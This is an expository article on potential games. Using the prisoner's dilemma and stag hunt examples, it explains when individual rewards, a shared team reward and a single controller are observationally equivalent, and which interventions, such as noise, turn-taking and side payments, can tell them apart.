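# Potential games and the observational equivalence of team rewards and individual rewards

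## Two explanations of the same behaviour

In game theory, a potential game is one in which every agent has the same incentives to change its own action as it would have if all the agents were trying to maximise a single shared function. The agents can be people, firms or computer programs, and their interests can still conflict sharply. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a set of MIT economics lecture slides, gives the example of competing firms, whose incentives look like those of players with a common payoff even though their interests conflict.

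An observer who sees only what such agents choose can explain their choices by supposing either that each agent pursues its own reward or that all of them pursue the same reward, as a team does. Economists face this problem when they ask whether firms are colluding or whether a couple pools its income. It also arises when someone claims that a group of AI agents has a goal.

### The prisoner's dilemma

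A game consists of a set of agents, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each agent. The payoff is a number that depends on everyone's actions and that the agent tries to maximize. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

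An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting brings 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects, so it is the best response either way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per agent, in which each action is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its action alone. The dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, which leaves both agents worse off than mutual cooperation would. They cannot reach mutual cooperation by switching one at a time, because the first to switch drops from 1 to 0.

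### One function for two payoffs

An exact potential function, P, assigns a single number to each combination of actions. Whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, P must change by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Write uᵢ for the payoff of agent i, aᵢ and bᵢ for two of its actions, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. The condition is then

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

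for every agent, every pair of its actions and everything the others might do. A potential game is a game for which such a P exists.

In the dilemma, we can set P to 0 at mutual cooperation, because only differences in P matter. If one agent defects, its payoff rises from 3 to 5, so P must rise by 2. If the other agent then defects too, its own payoff rises from 0 to 1, so P must rise by 1 more, to 3.

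| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | P | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | 2 | 5 |
| cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

To check one deviation by hand, suppose agent 1 cooperates while agent 2 defects. Agent 1's payoff is 0. If it defects instead, its payoff rises to 1 and P rises from 2 to 3, so both increase by 1. Agent 2's payoff falls from 5 to 1, but this does not affect the check, because agent 2 did not change its action.

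The construction works because the gains the agents make by defecting, as they move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, add up to the same total whichever agent defects first. In other games the totals can differ. Yildiz gives a dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each agent 5, a lone defector gets 6 while the other agent gets 0, and mutual defection pays the first agent 1 and the second 2. If the first agent defects first, the gains are 1 and then 2. If the second defects first, they are 1 and then 1. P would have to rise by 3 in one case and 2 in the other between the same two outcomes, so the game has no exact potential, although both agents still do best to defect.

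Matching pennies fails more thoroughly. One player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to turn a coin over. These improvements form a cycle, so P would have to rise for ever. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) showed in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that every finite game splits into a potential part, a nonstrategic part and a "harmonic" part that consists of such cycles. Potential games have no harmonic part. For two agents with h and k actions, that part has (h − 1)(k − 1) dimensions. To have an exact potential, a two-agent game's payoffs must therefore satisfy one equation if each agent has two actions, and 81 if each has ten.

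The dilemma's payoffs differ from P in a simple way. When the partner cooperates, an agent gets 3 more than P, whether it cooperates itself (3 against 0) or defects (5 against 2). When the partner defects, the agent gets 2 less than P, again whichever it does. Each payoff is P plus a nonstrategic term, meaning a quantity that depends only on what the others do. All potential games have this form, and no other games do:

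uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + nᵢ(a₋ᵢ)

*Separable Games* (Arditti, Como and Fagnani, 2020) proves this by rearranging the definition. Putting the terms for each outcome on the same side gives uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The difference between payoff and potential is the same whichever action agent i takes, so it can depend only on the other agents' actions. Conversely, if uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + nᵢ(a₋ᵢ), then nᵢ cancels whenever only agent i changes its action, and the change in payoff equals the change in P.

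A game in which all agents have the same payoff is a common interest game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, define a potential game as the sum of a common interest game and a nonstrategic game. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* characterises the same class but calls the two components "coordination games" and "dummy games".

### The potential is not welfare

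Welfare is the sum of the agents' own payoffs. In the dilemma, welfare is 6, 5 and 2 with zero, one and two defectors, while P is 0, 2 and 3, so P is highest where welfare is lowest. The agents act as if they shared a goal, but they may not care about each other at all. When one agent defects from mutual cooperation, P rises by 2, which is that agent's gain. The partner's payoff also contains P, but the partner's nonstrategic term drops from 3 to −2, so the partner's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

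Candogan and colleagues proved that, in general, the nonstrategic terms don't affect which outcomes are equilibria but strongly affect how good those outcomes are. In any game that has equilibria in which nobody randomises, changing only the nonstrategic terms can make these equilibria coincide with the Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the dilemma, dropping the terms is enough. Each agent then receives P, so mutual defection pays 3 to each, and neither could do better in any other outcome. The agents have the same reasons to defect in both games, but mutual defection yields the lowest total payoff in the original dilemma and the highest in the altered game.

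The idea began with congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal studied in 1973. In these games, agents choose among roads or other facilities, and the cost of each facility depends on how many agents use it. Rosenthal used a potential function to prove that these games always have a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined the general class in *Potential Games* (1996) and proved a converse, that every finite potential game has the form of a congestion game. Others applied the idea to markets, including Margaret Slade, who asked what function an oligopoly appears to maximise.

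Drivers' choice of roads is another case where optimising P can fail to maximise welfare. Suppose a short road takes 10 minutes with one driver on it and 15 with two, while a long road always takes 18. Both drivers take the short road, since 15 is less than 18, and together they spend 30 minutes. If one of them took the long road, the total would fall to 28, but that driver would lose 3 minutes. The drivers act as if to minimise P, which here adds up, for each road, the time with one user, the time with two, and so on up to the actual number of users. If one driver switched to the long road, P would rise by the same 3 minutes, from 10 + 15 = 25 to 10 + 18 = 28. P leaves out the 5 minutes by which each driver delays the other on the short road.

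Two looser notions of potential are common. With a weighted potential, each agent's change in payoff is a fixed positive multiple of the change in P, and the multiple can differ between agents. With an ordinal potential, the agent's payoff and P only have to move in the same direction. Yildiz's lopsided dilemma has an ordinal potential.

### Three hypotheses about what the agents are after

Somebody who watches a potential game and wants to explain the choices has three hypotheses to consider.

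1. Individual rewards: each agent tries to increase its own payoff, which may differ from the payoffs of the others.
2. A team reward: every agent has the reward P, but each picks only its own action, given what it expects the rest to do.
3. A single controller: one decision-maker picks all the actions together so as to make P as large as possible.

Individual rewards and a team reward lead to the same best responses, because the nonstrategic term cancels whenever an agent compares its own actions. The Nash equilibria are therefore the same, including those in which agents randomise. Agents also adjust their actions along the same paths. If the two agents in the dilemma begin by cooperating and take turns to improve their own rewards, P goes from 0 to 2 to 3 and stops. In any finite potential game, such a process raises P at each step until it ends at a Nash equilibrium. To an observer, the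 agents would appear to pursue a common goal, though each may consider only its own payoff. Behaviour also matches when agents make random errors, provided that the frequency of an error depends only on how much it reduces the reward of the agent who makes it.

The equivalence assumes that each agent chooses by comparing the actions available to it. It can fail for agents who reason differently. Suppose two agents first find the outcome with the largest total payoff and then each do their part in it. They cooperate under the payoffs of the dilemma but defect if each receives P as its payoff instead.

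A single controller that maximises P is easier to distinguish from separate agents. The combination of actions that maximises P is always a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise some agent could raise P by changing its action alone. But a game can have other equilibria. Suppose two agents each get 2 when both choose left, 1 when both choose right and 0 otherwise. Then P can be that common payoff, and both choosing right is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone gets 0. Separate agents might settle there even though they have the same reward, but a controller never would. The dilemma has only one equilibrium, so all three hypotheses predict mutual defection.

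### Equivalent with respect to which data?

Econometrics, the statistical side of economics, has precise terms for this situation. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) starts from what an investigator could learn from unlimited data of a given type. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if the same data, however extensive, could have come from either. A quantity is identifiable if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. Both definitions depend on the type of data and on a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data arise.

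Lewbel's textbook example is the separation of supply from demand. In 1915 Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upwards was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More years of prices and quantities would not have been enough to separate the two curves. Economists can separate them by using data on something that shifts demand but not supply, such as buyers' incomes.

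The same is true of the dilemma. If a million pairs of agents each play it once and every pair defects, all three hypotheses fit, and observing another million pairs would not help distinguish them. A game with several equilibria could distinguish a controller from separate agents. Distinguishing individual rewards from a team reward requires a situation in which an agent can affect what its partner does, because only then can the nonstrategic term matter to the agent's choice. If a defecting agent's partner switches from defection to cooperation, the agent gains 4 but P falls by 1.

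New conditions can also help distinguish the two explanations, but this depends on whether the proponent of a team reward revises it to suit them. Suppose an authority fines every defector 3. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector brings −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Agents with individual rewards switch to cooperation. Agents whose team reward is still the old P, with its values of 0, 2 and 3, keep defecting. If the agents cooperate, the old P is refuted. However, its proponent can work out a potential for the new game that fits perfectly, with values of 0 for mutual cooperation, −1 for one defector and −3 for two.

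Subtracting the fines the pair pays from the old P gives the same three numbers. Someone who had announced that formula before the fine was introduced would have made a prediction that could have failed, and it would have been right, though assuming individual rewards leads to the same prediction of cooperation. Someone who computes a new P after each change doesn't risk being wrong, because a suitable P exists by definition as long as the game remains a potential game, whatever the agents' goals are.

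## A stag hunt between two agents: the choices that look the same

In a stag hunt, two agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. They catch a stag only if both hunt it, and each then gets a payoff of 4. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that hunts stag alone gets 0. Both therefore do best by hunting stag together, but each risks getting nothing if it tries. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt has several Nash equilibria, which gives the three hypotheses more opportunity to differ.

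### The potential of the stag hunt

To find P, we can set it to 3 when both agents hunt hare. If agent 1 switches to stag, its payoff falls from 3 to 0, so P must fall by 3, to 0. If agent 2 then switches too, its payoff rises from 3 to 4, so P must rise by 1, to 1. By symmetry, P is also 0 when only agent 2 hunts stag.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | P | Payoff minus P (agent 1, agent 2) | Sum of payoffs |
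|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stag | stag | 4, 4 | 1 | 3, 3 | 8 |
| stag | hare | 0, 3 | 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| hare | stag | 3, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| hare | hare | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 | 6 |

The nonstrategic term, payoff minus P, is 3 when the partner hunts stag and 0 when the partner hunts hare. Because of this difference, each agent's payoff is highest when both hunt stag, but P is highest when both hunt hare.

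The two rewards also differ in whether the partner's choice affects what a hare hunter gets. If its reward is its own payoff, it gets 3 whatever the partner does. If its reward is P, it gets 3 when the partner also hunts hare and 0 when the partner hunts stag. But neither agent can influence the other within a single round, so this difference doesn't affect what they choose.

### Beliefs and equilibria

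Suppose an agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability q. Under individual rewards, stag brings 4q on average and hare brings 3, so the agent gains 4q − 3 by choosing stag. Under the team reward P, stag brings q and hare brings 3(1 − q), so the gain is q − 3(1 − q), which is also 4q − 3. The nonstrategic term in the individual rewards adds 3q to the value of both actions, so it does not affect the comparison. Under either reward, the agent hunts stag if q is above 3/4 and hare if q is below 3/4.

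This threshold determines the Nash equilibria: both agents hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare. In this last equilibrium, each agent's expected reward is 3 under individual rewards and 3/4 under the team reward, but in neither case can an agent gain by changing its strategy alone.

The two hypotheses have the same equilibria, but agents might have different reasons for choosing among them. If both agents play their part in the equilibrium with the highest reward, they hunt stag under individual rewards and hare under the team reward.

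Agents can also coordinate through a signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each agent its own part, and neither agent can gain by disobeying. Let x be the probability that the mediator tells both to hunt stag, and y the probability that it sends agent 1 after stag and agent 2 after hare. When agent 1 hears "stag", it is willing to obey if

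x(4 − 3) + y(0 − 3) ≥ 0,

that is, if x is at least 3y. With P in place of its payoff, the condition is x(1 − 0) + y(0 − 3) ≥ 0, which is the same. The other three conditions (agent 1 hears "hare", agent 2 hears either word) also match, because the message changes only what an agent believes about its partner. Together the conditions imply that the agents choose different animals at most 3/8 of the time. If an observer saw more mismatches than that in the long run, both hypotheses would be in trouble, but the observer would have no reason to favour one over the other.

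Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, study when a game has only one possible outcome even when agents can hand their choices to an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel. The stag hunt has more than one, since an intermediary could have both agents hunt stag or both hunt hare.

If the intermediary cannot punish an agent that stays out, the agent compares delegating with committing to one action while its partner goes on delegating. The partner behaves the same way in both cases, so the nonstrategic term cancels again. If the intermediary can punish, the term no longer cancels, because the agent compares delegating with the lowest reward its partner could hold it to. That reward is 3 under individual rewards, since hare yields 3 whatever the partner does. It is 3/4 under the team reward, where the partner does the most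 damage by hunting stag three times out of four.

Suppose the intermediary proposes that both agents hunt hare half the time and otherwise split up, each hunting stag equally often. Under individual rewards, an agent would get 2.25 from this, so it would refuse. Under the team reward, it would get 1.5, which is better than the punishment, so it would accept. The hypotheses predict different choices here because an agent's decision to stay out changes what its partner does.

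All these results concern a team whose reward is P. A team that maximized the total payoff would behave differently. Its members would value stag at 8q + 3(1 − q) and hare at 3q + 6(1 − q), so they would hunt stag whenever q was above 3/8. If an observer knew that each agent believed its partner would hunt stag with probability 1/2, a single choice would show whether the agents were maximizing the total payoff. They would hunt stag if they were, and hare if they were pursuing P or their own payoffs.

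### What best responses leave open

We can learn only the threshold of 3/4 from an agent's best responses in the stag hunt. Doubling all of one agent's payoffs would not change its threshold.

Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, call two games best-response equivalent if each agent has the same best responses in both, whatever it believes the others will do. A stricter relation, von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence, requires each agent's payoff in one game to equal a positive constant times its payoff in the other, plus a term that depends only on the other agents' actions. A game is equivalent to a common interest game in this stricter sense exactly when it is a weighted potential game.

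Morris and Ui proved that best-response equivalence requires much less, except in certain games. The constant may differ between pairs of actions, and it only has to exist for pairs that can tie for best under some belief. Many games that are not potential games therefore have the same best responses as a common interest game.

In one of their examples, two agents have three actions each, and the payoffs contain two positive numbers, x and y:

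| Own action | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | −x | −2x |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2y | −y | y |

If an agent's beliefs make action 1 better than action 2, they also make action 2 better than action 3, and the same holds with 1 and 3 exchanged. The agent's best response therefore depends only on how actions 1 and 3 each compare with action 2, and these comparisons do not depend on the size of x or y. The game has an exact potential when x and y are equal. When they differ, it has neither an exact nor a weighted potential, but the best responses stay the same. Even then, a team reward accounts for every best response, although the payoffs do not have the form of a potential plus nonstrategic terms.

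Which relation matters depends on the kind of data an observer has. As Morris and Ui point out, an argument only about equilibria needs only best-response equivalence, while studies of agents who choose with random errors often rely on the stricter relation. An agent that errs may choose its second-best or third-best action, and how often it chooses each can reveal payoff differences that can't be inferred from its best responses. In the example above, the frequencies of actions 1 and 3 would show whether x and y differ.

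### Adding noise

Errors do not help to distinguish team rewards from individual rewards in the stag hunt itself. A standard model of noisy behaviour is logit choice, in which an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures precision. At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing a best response.

When β = 1 and the partner hunts stag, the agent hunts stag with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³) under individual rewards and e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) under the team reward. Both equal 73%, because the nonstrategic term multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, e³. If the partner hunts hare, the agent hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 5%, under either hypothesis.

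The agents now play over many rounds. In each round, one agent, picked at random, sees what its partner is doing and chooses again by the logit rule. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) analyses revision processes of this kind. In a potential game, the long-run share of time the agents spend in an outcome is proportional to exp(βP).

To see why, compare two outcomes that differ only in agent 1's action, such as both agents hunting stag and agent 1 alone hunting hare. When agent 1 revises, it chooses hare with probability e⁰/(e¹ + e⁰) and stag with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰). Moves in the two directions balance if the agents spend e times as long in the first outcome as in the second. This ratio equals exp(1 − 0), the exponential of the difference in P. The same argument works for every pair of outcomes that differ in one agent's action. Shares of time proportional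 to exp(βP) therefore balance all the moves, so the process leaves those shares unchanged.

For β = 1, the weights are e³ ≈ 20.1 for both hare, e ≈ 2.7 for both stag, and 1 for each mixed outcome. Dividing by their sum gives about 81% for both hare, 11% for both stag, and 4% for each mixed outcome.

A single controller that chose among the four outcomes by the logit rule, with P as its reward, would produce exactly these percentages. Noise makes the controller harder to tell from the agents if an observer sees only how often each outcome occurs, because without noise two agents might have kept choosing stag indefinitely.

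The order of the outcomes would still help distinguish the two agents from a controller that made a fresh choice each round. Agents who revise one at a time never go directly from both hunting stag to both hunting hare, and if both are hunting stag, there is a 73% chance that both still are a round later. The controller would pick stag for both 11% of the time, whatever had happened before. However, a controller that reconsidered one agent's action at a time would generate the same sequences as the agents.

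The match with a controller also depends on when each agent revises. If both agents revise simultaneously, each responding to the other's last choice, the long-run shares for β = 1 are 72% for both hare, 2% for both stag and 13% for each mixed outcome. Each agent still hunts stag 15% of the time, but the two coordinate less well, and a controller with logit errors and reward P would not produce these shares. Individual rewards and the team reward still give the same shares, because each agent's choice rule has not changed.

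In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) studied arbitrary rules for which players may revise their strategies. They found that when errors become very rare, play still converges to the set of Nash equilibria in the wider class of best-response potential games. Outside exact potential games, however, the process can fail to select the outcome with the highest potential.

Even in the stag hunt, this selection can take a long time. At β = 10, the formula puts almost all the weight on both agents hunting hare. But a pair that starts by hunting stag changes only when one agent makes an error, which has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 per round, and the pair returns to stag after half of these errors. The pair therefore takes about 44,000 rounds on average to reach the state where both hunt hare. An observer with a few hundred rounds of data would see two agents who hunt stag.

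We can also use the noisy frequencies to test a team reward under new conditions. Suppose a shared stag becomes worth 6 to each agent instead of 4. A new potential assigns 3 to both stag and 3 to both hare, and for β = 1 the long-run share of each becomes about 48%. Someone who believed the agents were pursuing the old P would have predicted that the shares would stay at 81% for both hare and 11% for both stag. The new potential fits, but only because someone worked it out after the change, as with the fines in the dilemma.

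### Eight payoffs, four of them invisible

A game between two agents with two actions each has eight payoffs. Candogan and colleagues showed that the space of such games has four nonstrategic dimensions, three potential dimensions and one harmonic dimension.

The nonstrategic dimensions are each agent's average payoffs over its own two actions, one for each action the partner can take. In the stag hunt, an agent averages 3.5 when the partner hunts stag and 1.5 when the partner hunts hare, which gives two numbers per agent and four in all. These averages are larger than the 3 and 0 in the table above because P also contains a part that an agent's own action does not affect, and Candogan and colleagues count that part as nonstrategic too.

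*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) offers a way to interpret the remaining dimensions. It splits a game into simpler games that differ in which agents' choices matter, and averages evenly over the other agents' actions. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either, stag is worth 2 and hare 3, so an agent's own choice contributes −0.5 for stag and +0.5 for hare. Matching the partner's choice adds 1, and a mismatch subtracts 1. For example, the payoff of 4 when both hunt stag is 3.5 − 0.5 + 1, where 3.5 is an agent's average payoff when its partner hunts stag.

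The three potential dimensions are agent 1's leaning, agent 2's leaning and the value of matching that they share. The harmonic dimension measures how far the agents disagree about matching. It is zero in the stag hunt, where a match is worth the same to both, and it is the only nonzero dimension in matching pennies.

| Component | Dimensions | In the stag hunt | Effect on an agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
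| Nonstrategic | 4 | averages of 3.5 and 1.5 for each agent | none |
| Potential | 3 | two leanings of 0.5 towards hare; matching worth 1 | yes, and a team reward can reproduce it |
| Harmonic | 1 | 0 | yes, and no exact potential can reproduce it |

An observer who knew β and watched the agents' logit choices could recover four payoff differences, one for each agent and each action of its partner. These would determine the potential and harmonic components. The observer could not recover the four nonstrategic numbers, however long they watched. An agent that benefits when its partner hunts stag could make the same choices as one that is harmed when its partner does so.

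The harmonic dimension is therefore the only one that could be evidence against a team reward within this game. Sandholm describes Monderer and Shapley's simple test for it, in which the agents take turns switching actions until they are back where they began, and the payoff changes of the agent switching at each step are added up. Starting from both stag, agent 1 switches to hare and its payoff changes by −1, then agent 2 switches to hare and its payoff changes by +3. Agent 1 then returns to stag, for a change of −3, and agent 2 does the same, for a change of +1. The total is zero, as it must be in a potential game.

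A small harmonic component can be hard to detect. Suppose agent 1 gets an extra 0.25 when the agents make the same choice and loses 0.25 when they don't, while the opposite holds for agent 2. The changes around the cycle are now −1.5, +2.5, −3.5 and +0.5, which add up to −2, so no exact potential exists. Agent 1 now hunts stag when q is above 70%, and agent 2 when q is above 83%. But the same two thresholds result from a common reward of 0 when both hunt stag, 1.6 when both hunt hare, −0.5 when only agent 1 hunts stag and −0.9 when only agent 2 does, so best responses don't reveal that the exact potential is missing.

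An observer who knew that both agents had the same β could detect the problem from their logit errors. Otherwise, a proponent of the team reward could assume that agent 1's β is 5/3 times agent 2's, and the common reward would again fit every choice probability.

In larger games, payoffs must satisfy more equations to have an exact potential. If every agent has h actions, 1/h of the dimensions are nonstrategic, regardless of the number of agents. With two agents and ten actions each, 20 of the 200 dimensions are nonstrategic and 99 are potential. With ten agents and two actions each, half of the 10,240 dimensions are nonstrategic, 1,023 are potential and 4,097 are harmonic. Payoffs picked at random would almost never satisfy the 4,097 equations that a potential game requires in the second case.

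Few large games will pass such a test exactly, so it can be useful to measure how close a game is to a potential game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) does this using the decomposition, with a score of zero for games that have no potential component.

Choices in the stag hunt do rule out a zero-sum game, in which one agent gains exactly what the other loses. If matching were worth +1 to one agent in such a game, it would be worth −1 to the other. In the stag hunt it is worth +1 to both, and nonstrategic terms cannot change that.

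With three agents, even this conclusion can fail. Hwang and Rey-Bellet showed that a standard model of three or more competing firms is strategically equivalent both to a common interest game and to a zero-sum game. When two firms affect each other's profits, we can add an offsetting amount to the profit of a third firm, whose choice does not affect that amount. This keeps every firm's incentives the same but makes the payoffs add up to zero. An observer could then describe the same choices as those of a team or of complete rivals.

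### When a single controller looks different

A single controller that makes no errors and has the reward P will always have both agents hunt hare, since P is highest there, at 3. Separate agents can also remain at both stag, where P is 1, because P drops to 0 if either agent switches alone. Sandholm notes that an outcome in which nobody randomises is a Nash equilibrium of a potential game exactly when it is a local maximum of P, meaning that no agent can raise P by switching alone. Both stag meets this condition, but the controller can still leave it for both hare because it can change both actions at once.

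If two agents consistently hunt stag, an observer can rule out a single controller that maximises P, but not one that maximises the total payoff, which would also choose stag for both. If the agents consistently hunt hare, all three hypotheses remain possible. The controller that maximises P leaves each agent with 3, whereas separate agents who settled on stag would each get 4.

The gap between a controller and separate agents disappears in some games where actions vary continuously. Abraham Neyman gave conditions for this in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997). Payoffs must be bounded, and each agent's set of actions must be convex, so that any action between two available actions is also available. The potential must be smooth (without kinks) and concave (its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points). Every correlated equilibrium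 then consists only of outcomes that maximise P, possibly with a random choice among them. If the action sets are also closed and bounded and the potential is strictly concave, there is exactly one correlated equilibrium.

For example, suppose two people each choose when to arrive for a meal, at any time from 0 to 10 o'clock. The first would like to arrive at 2 and the second at 8, and both dislike arriving apart. Each person's cost is the square of the gap from the preferred time plus the square of the gap between the two arrivals. If the arrival times are x and y, a potential is

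P = −(x − 2)² − (y − 8)² − (x − y)².

The first person's best response is halfway between 2 and y, and the second's is halfway between 8 and x. Only the times 4 and 6 satisfy both. A controller that maximised P would choose the same times, so all three hypotheses predict the same times. A controller that minimised the total cost would count the gap between the arrivals twice, once for each person, and choose 4.4 and 5.6.

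At an equilibrium inside the permitted range, P has zero slope in each agent's own direction, since otherwise that agent could gain by moving a little. If P is smooth, its slope is also zero in every other direction, including those where both agents move together. A concave function is at its maximum wherever its slope is zero in every direction.

Without smoothness, a concave shared reward can have an equilibrium that is worse than the joint optimum. Suppose two agents each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and both receive the smaller of the two efforts. This reward is concave but has a kink wherever the efforts are equal. If both agents choose 0, neither can raise the reward alone, though together they could raise it to 1. A single controller would choose full effort for both agents, while agents choosing separately might make no effort.

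The gap can also return if the agents can choose only from discrete options. If the two diners must arrive on the hour, 4 and 6 is still an equilibrium, but so are 3 and 5, and 5 and 7. At 3 and 5, the first person would do no better by arriving at 4, and the second would do no better by arriving at 6. P is −14 at both new equilibria and −12 at 4 and 6, so a controller would never choose either new one.

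A game can have a unique equilibrium without having a potential, a function that all the agents appear to maximise. Ui (2007), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, extended Neyman's uniqueness result for correlated equilibria to a broader class of games, including some without a potential.

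## The same stag hunt with turns, payments and repetition: the choices that differ

The nonstrategic term gives an agent 3 if its partner hunts stag and 0 if its partner hunts hare. In the simultaneous stag hunt, this term does not affect the agent's choice. But when an agent's choice influences its partner's, it also influences which amount the agent gets, so agents with individual rewards may choose differently from agents with the team reward P.

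Only the gap between the two amounts affects the agents' choices, so adding 10 to both would leave those choices the same under any of the conditions below. Two of the four nonstrategic dimensions, one per agent, can therefore affect behaviour when agents influence each other, and the other two never do. *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015) describes a similar division of games between two agents with two actions each. In that division, four dimensions determine the Nash outcome, two have no strategic effect, and two govern other features of behaviour.

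### Taking turns

Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees that choice before making its own. We solve this game backwards, starting with agent 2. Under either reward, agent 2's best response is to copy agent 1's choice, whether stag or hare.

If agent 1 foresees this, it is in effect choosing between both agents hunting stag and both hunting hare. Under individual rewards, it gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, so it hunts stag. Under the team reward, it gets 1 and 3 for those outcomes, so it hunts hare.

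To tell the two hypotheses apart, the observer has to let agent 1 choose for itself. If the observer forced agent 1 to hunt stag, agent 2 would hunt stag too under either hypothesis. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) models commitment as this kind of intervention, which fixes one agent's policy before the other responds.

Taking turns also removes the difference between a team and a single controller that maximises P. If both agents have the reward P, the first mover can take its part in the best outcome, and the second mover then maximises P by completing it. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, describe a game with one equilibrium worth 2 to each agent and another worth 1. The agents reach the one worth 2 whichever of them moves first. Fabella and Fabella (2012), in *The Robust Nash Equilibrium and Equilibrium Selection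 in 2x2 Coordination Games*, show that the same holds when the agents' payoffs differ, provided that one equilibrium is better for both. Agents with individual rewards therefore hunt stag whoever moves first, while a team with the reward P hunts hare.

In some games, having the agents take turns does not distinguish team rewards from individual rewards. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) presents two stag hunts with the same potential. One is our stag hunt with 3 subtracted from every payoff. In the other, using our names for the actions, each agent gets 3 when both hunt hare and 0 when both hunt stag. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets −1 and the stag hunter 0. The first mover in this second game would hunt hare under either kind of reward. Turns also make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because agent 2 defects whatever agent 1 does.

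Agent 1's choice must be binding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses a game in which one action gives an agent a payoff 1 lower than the other action would, whatever its partner does. The agent still gains by committing to the worse action, because its partner then responds in a way that gives the agent 2 instead of 1. Announcing the action without committing to it would not work, because the agent would want to switch to the better action and its partner would expect that.

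Agent 2 must also see agent 1's choice reliably. Suppose it sees a signal that is occasionally wrong. If agent 2 is certain that agent 1 will hunt hare, it will treat any sign of stag as an error and hunt hare anyway. Agent 1 then has no reason to hunt stag, even under individual rewards. But noise does not rule out the original outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, re-examined a game in which slight noise seemed to eliminate the advantage of moving first, and found that it always has an equilibrium close to the noiseless outcome if the agents can randomise.

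The observer should decide who moves first instead of letting the agents choose. In their 1993 paper, van Damme and Hurkens let each agent either commit in a first period or wait until a second, when it can respond to a partner who has already moved. Under these rules, if each agent in our stag hunt expects the other to commit to hare at once, it can do no better than hunt hare too. Two agents who hunt hare could therefore have either kind of reward.

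### Paying for the other agent's action

An observer can also ask how much reward agent 1 would pay to determine agent 2's action. The payment should go to someone outside the pair, because a transfer between teammates does not change the reward they share.

Suppose agent 1 is hunting hare. Under individual rewards, it would pay nothing to influence agent 2, because hare guarantees it a payoff of 3. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) makes this guaranteed payoff part of its definition of a stag hunt. Under the team reward, agent 1 would pay up to 3 to keep agent 2 on hare if the observer threatened to move agent 2 to stag.

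Under both hypotheses, if agent 1 is hunting stag, it wants agent 2 to hunt stag too, but this is worth four times as much to agent 1 under individual rewards as under team rewards.

| Agent 1 hunts | Value to agent 1 of agent 2 hunting stag instead of hare: individual rewards | The same value: team reward P |
|---|---|---|
| stag | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| hare | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

In both rows the values differ by 3, which is the gap in the nonstrategic term.

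The price that agent 2 would demand does not distinguish the hypotheses. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to an action and promises payments that depend on the outcome. To get the other agent to take a particular action, the leader must make up the difference between what that action pays and the most the agent could get from any other. If agent 1 hunts hare, agent 2 would need 3 to hunt stag. It would need the same amount whether it adds the payment to its own payoff or to P, because agent 2 is comparing its own actions.

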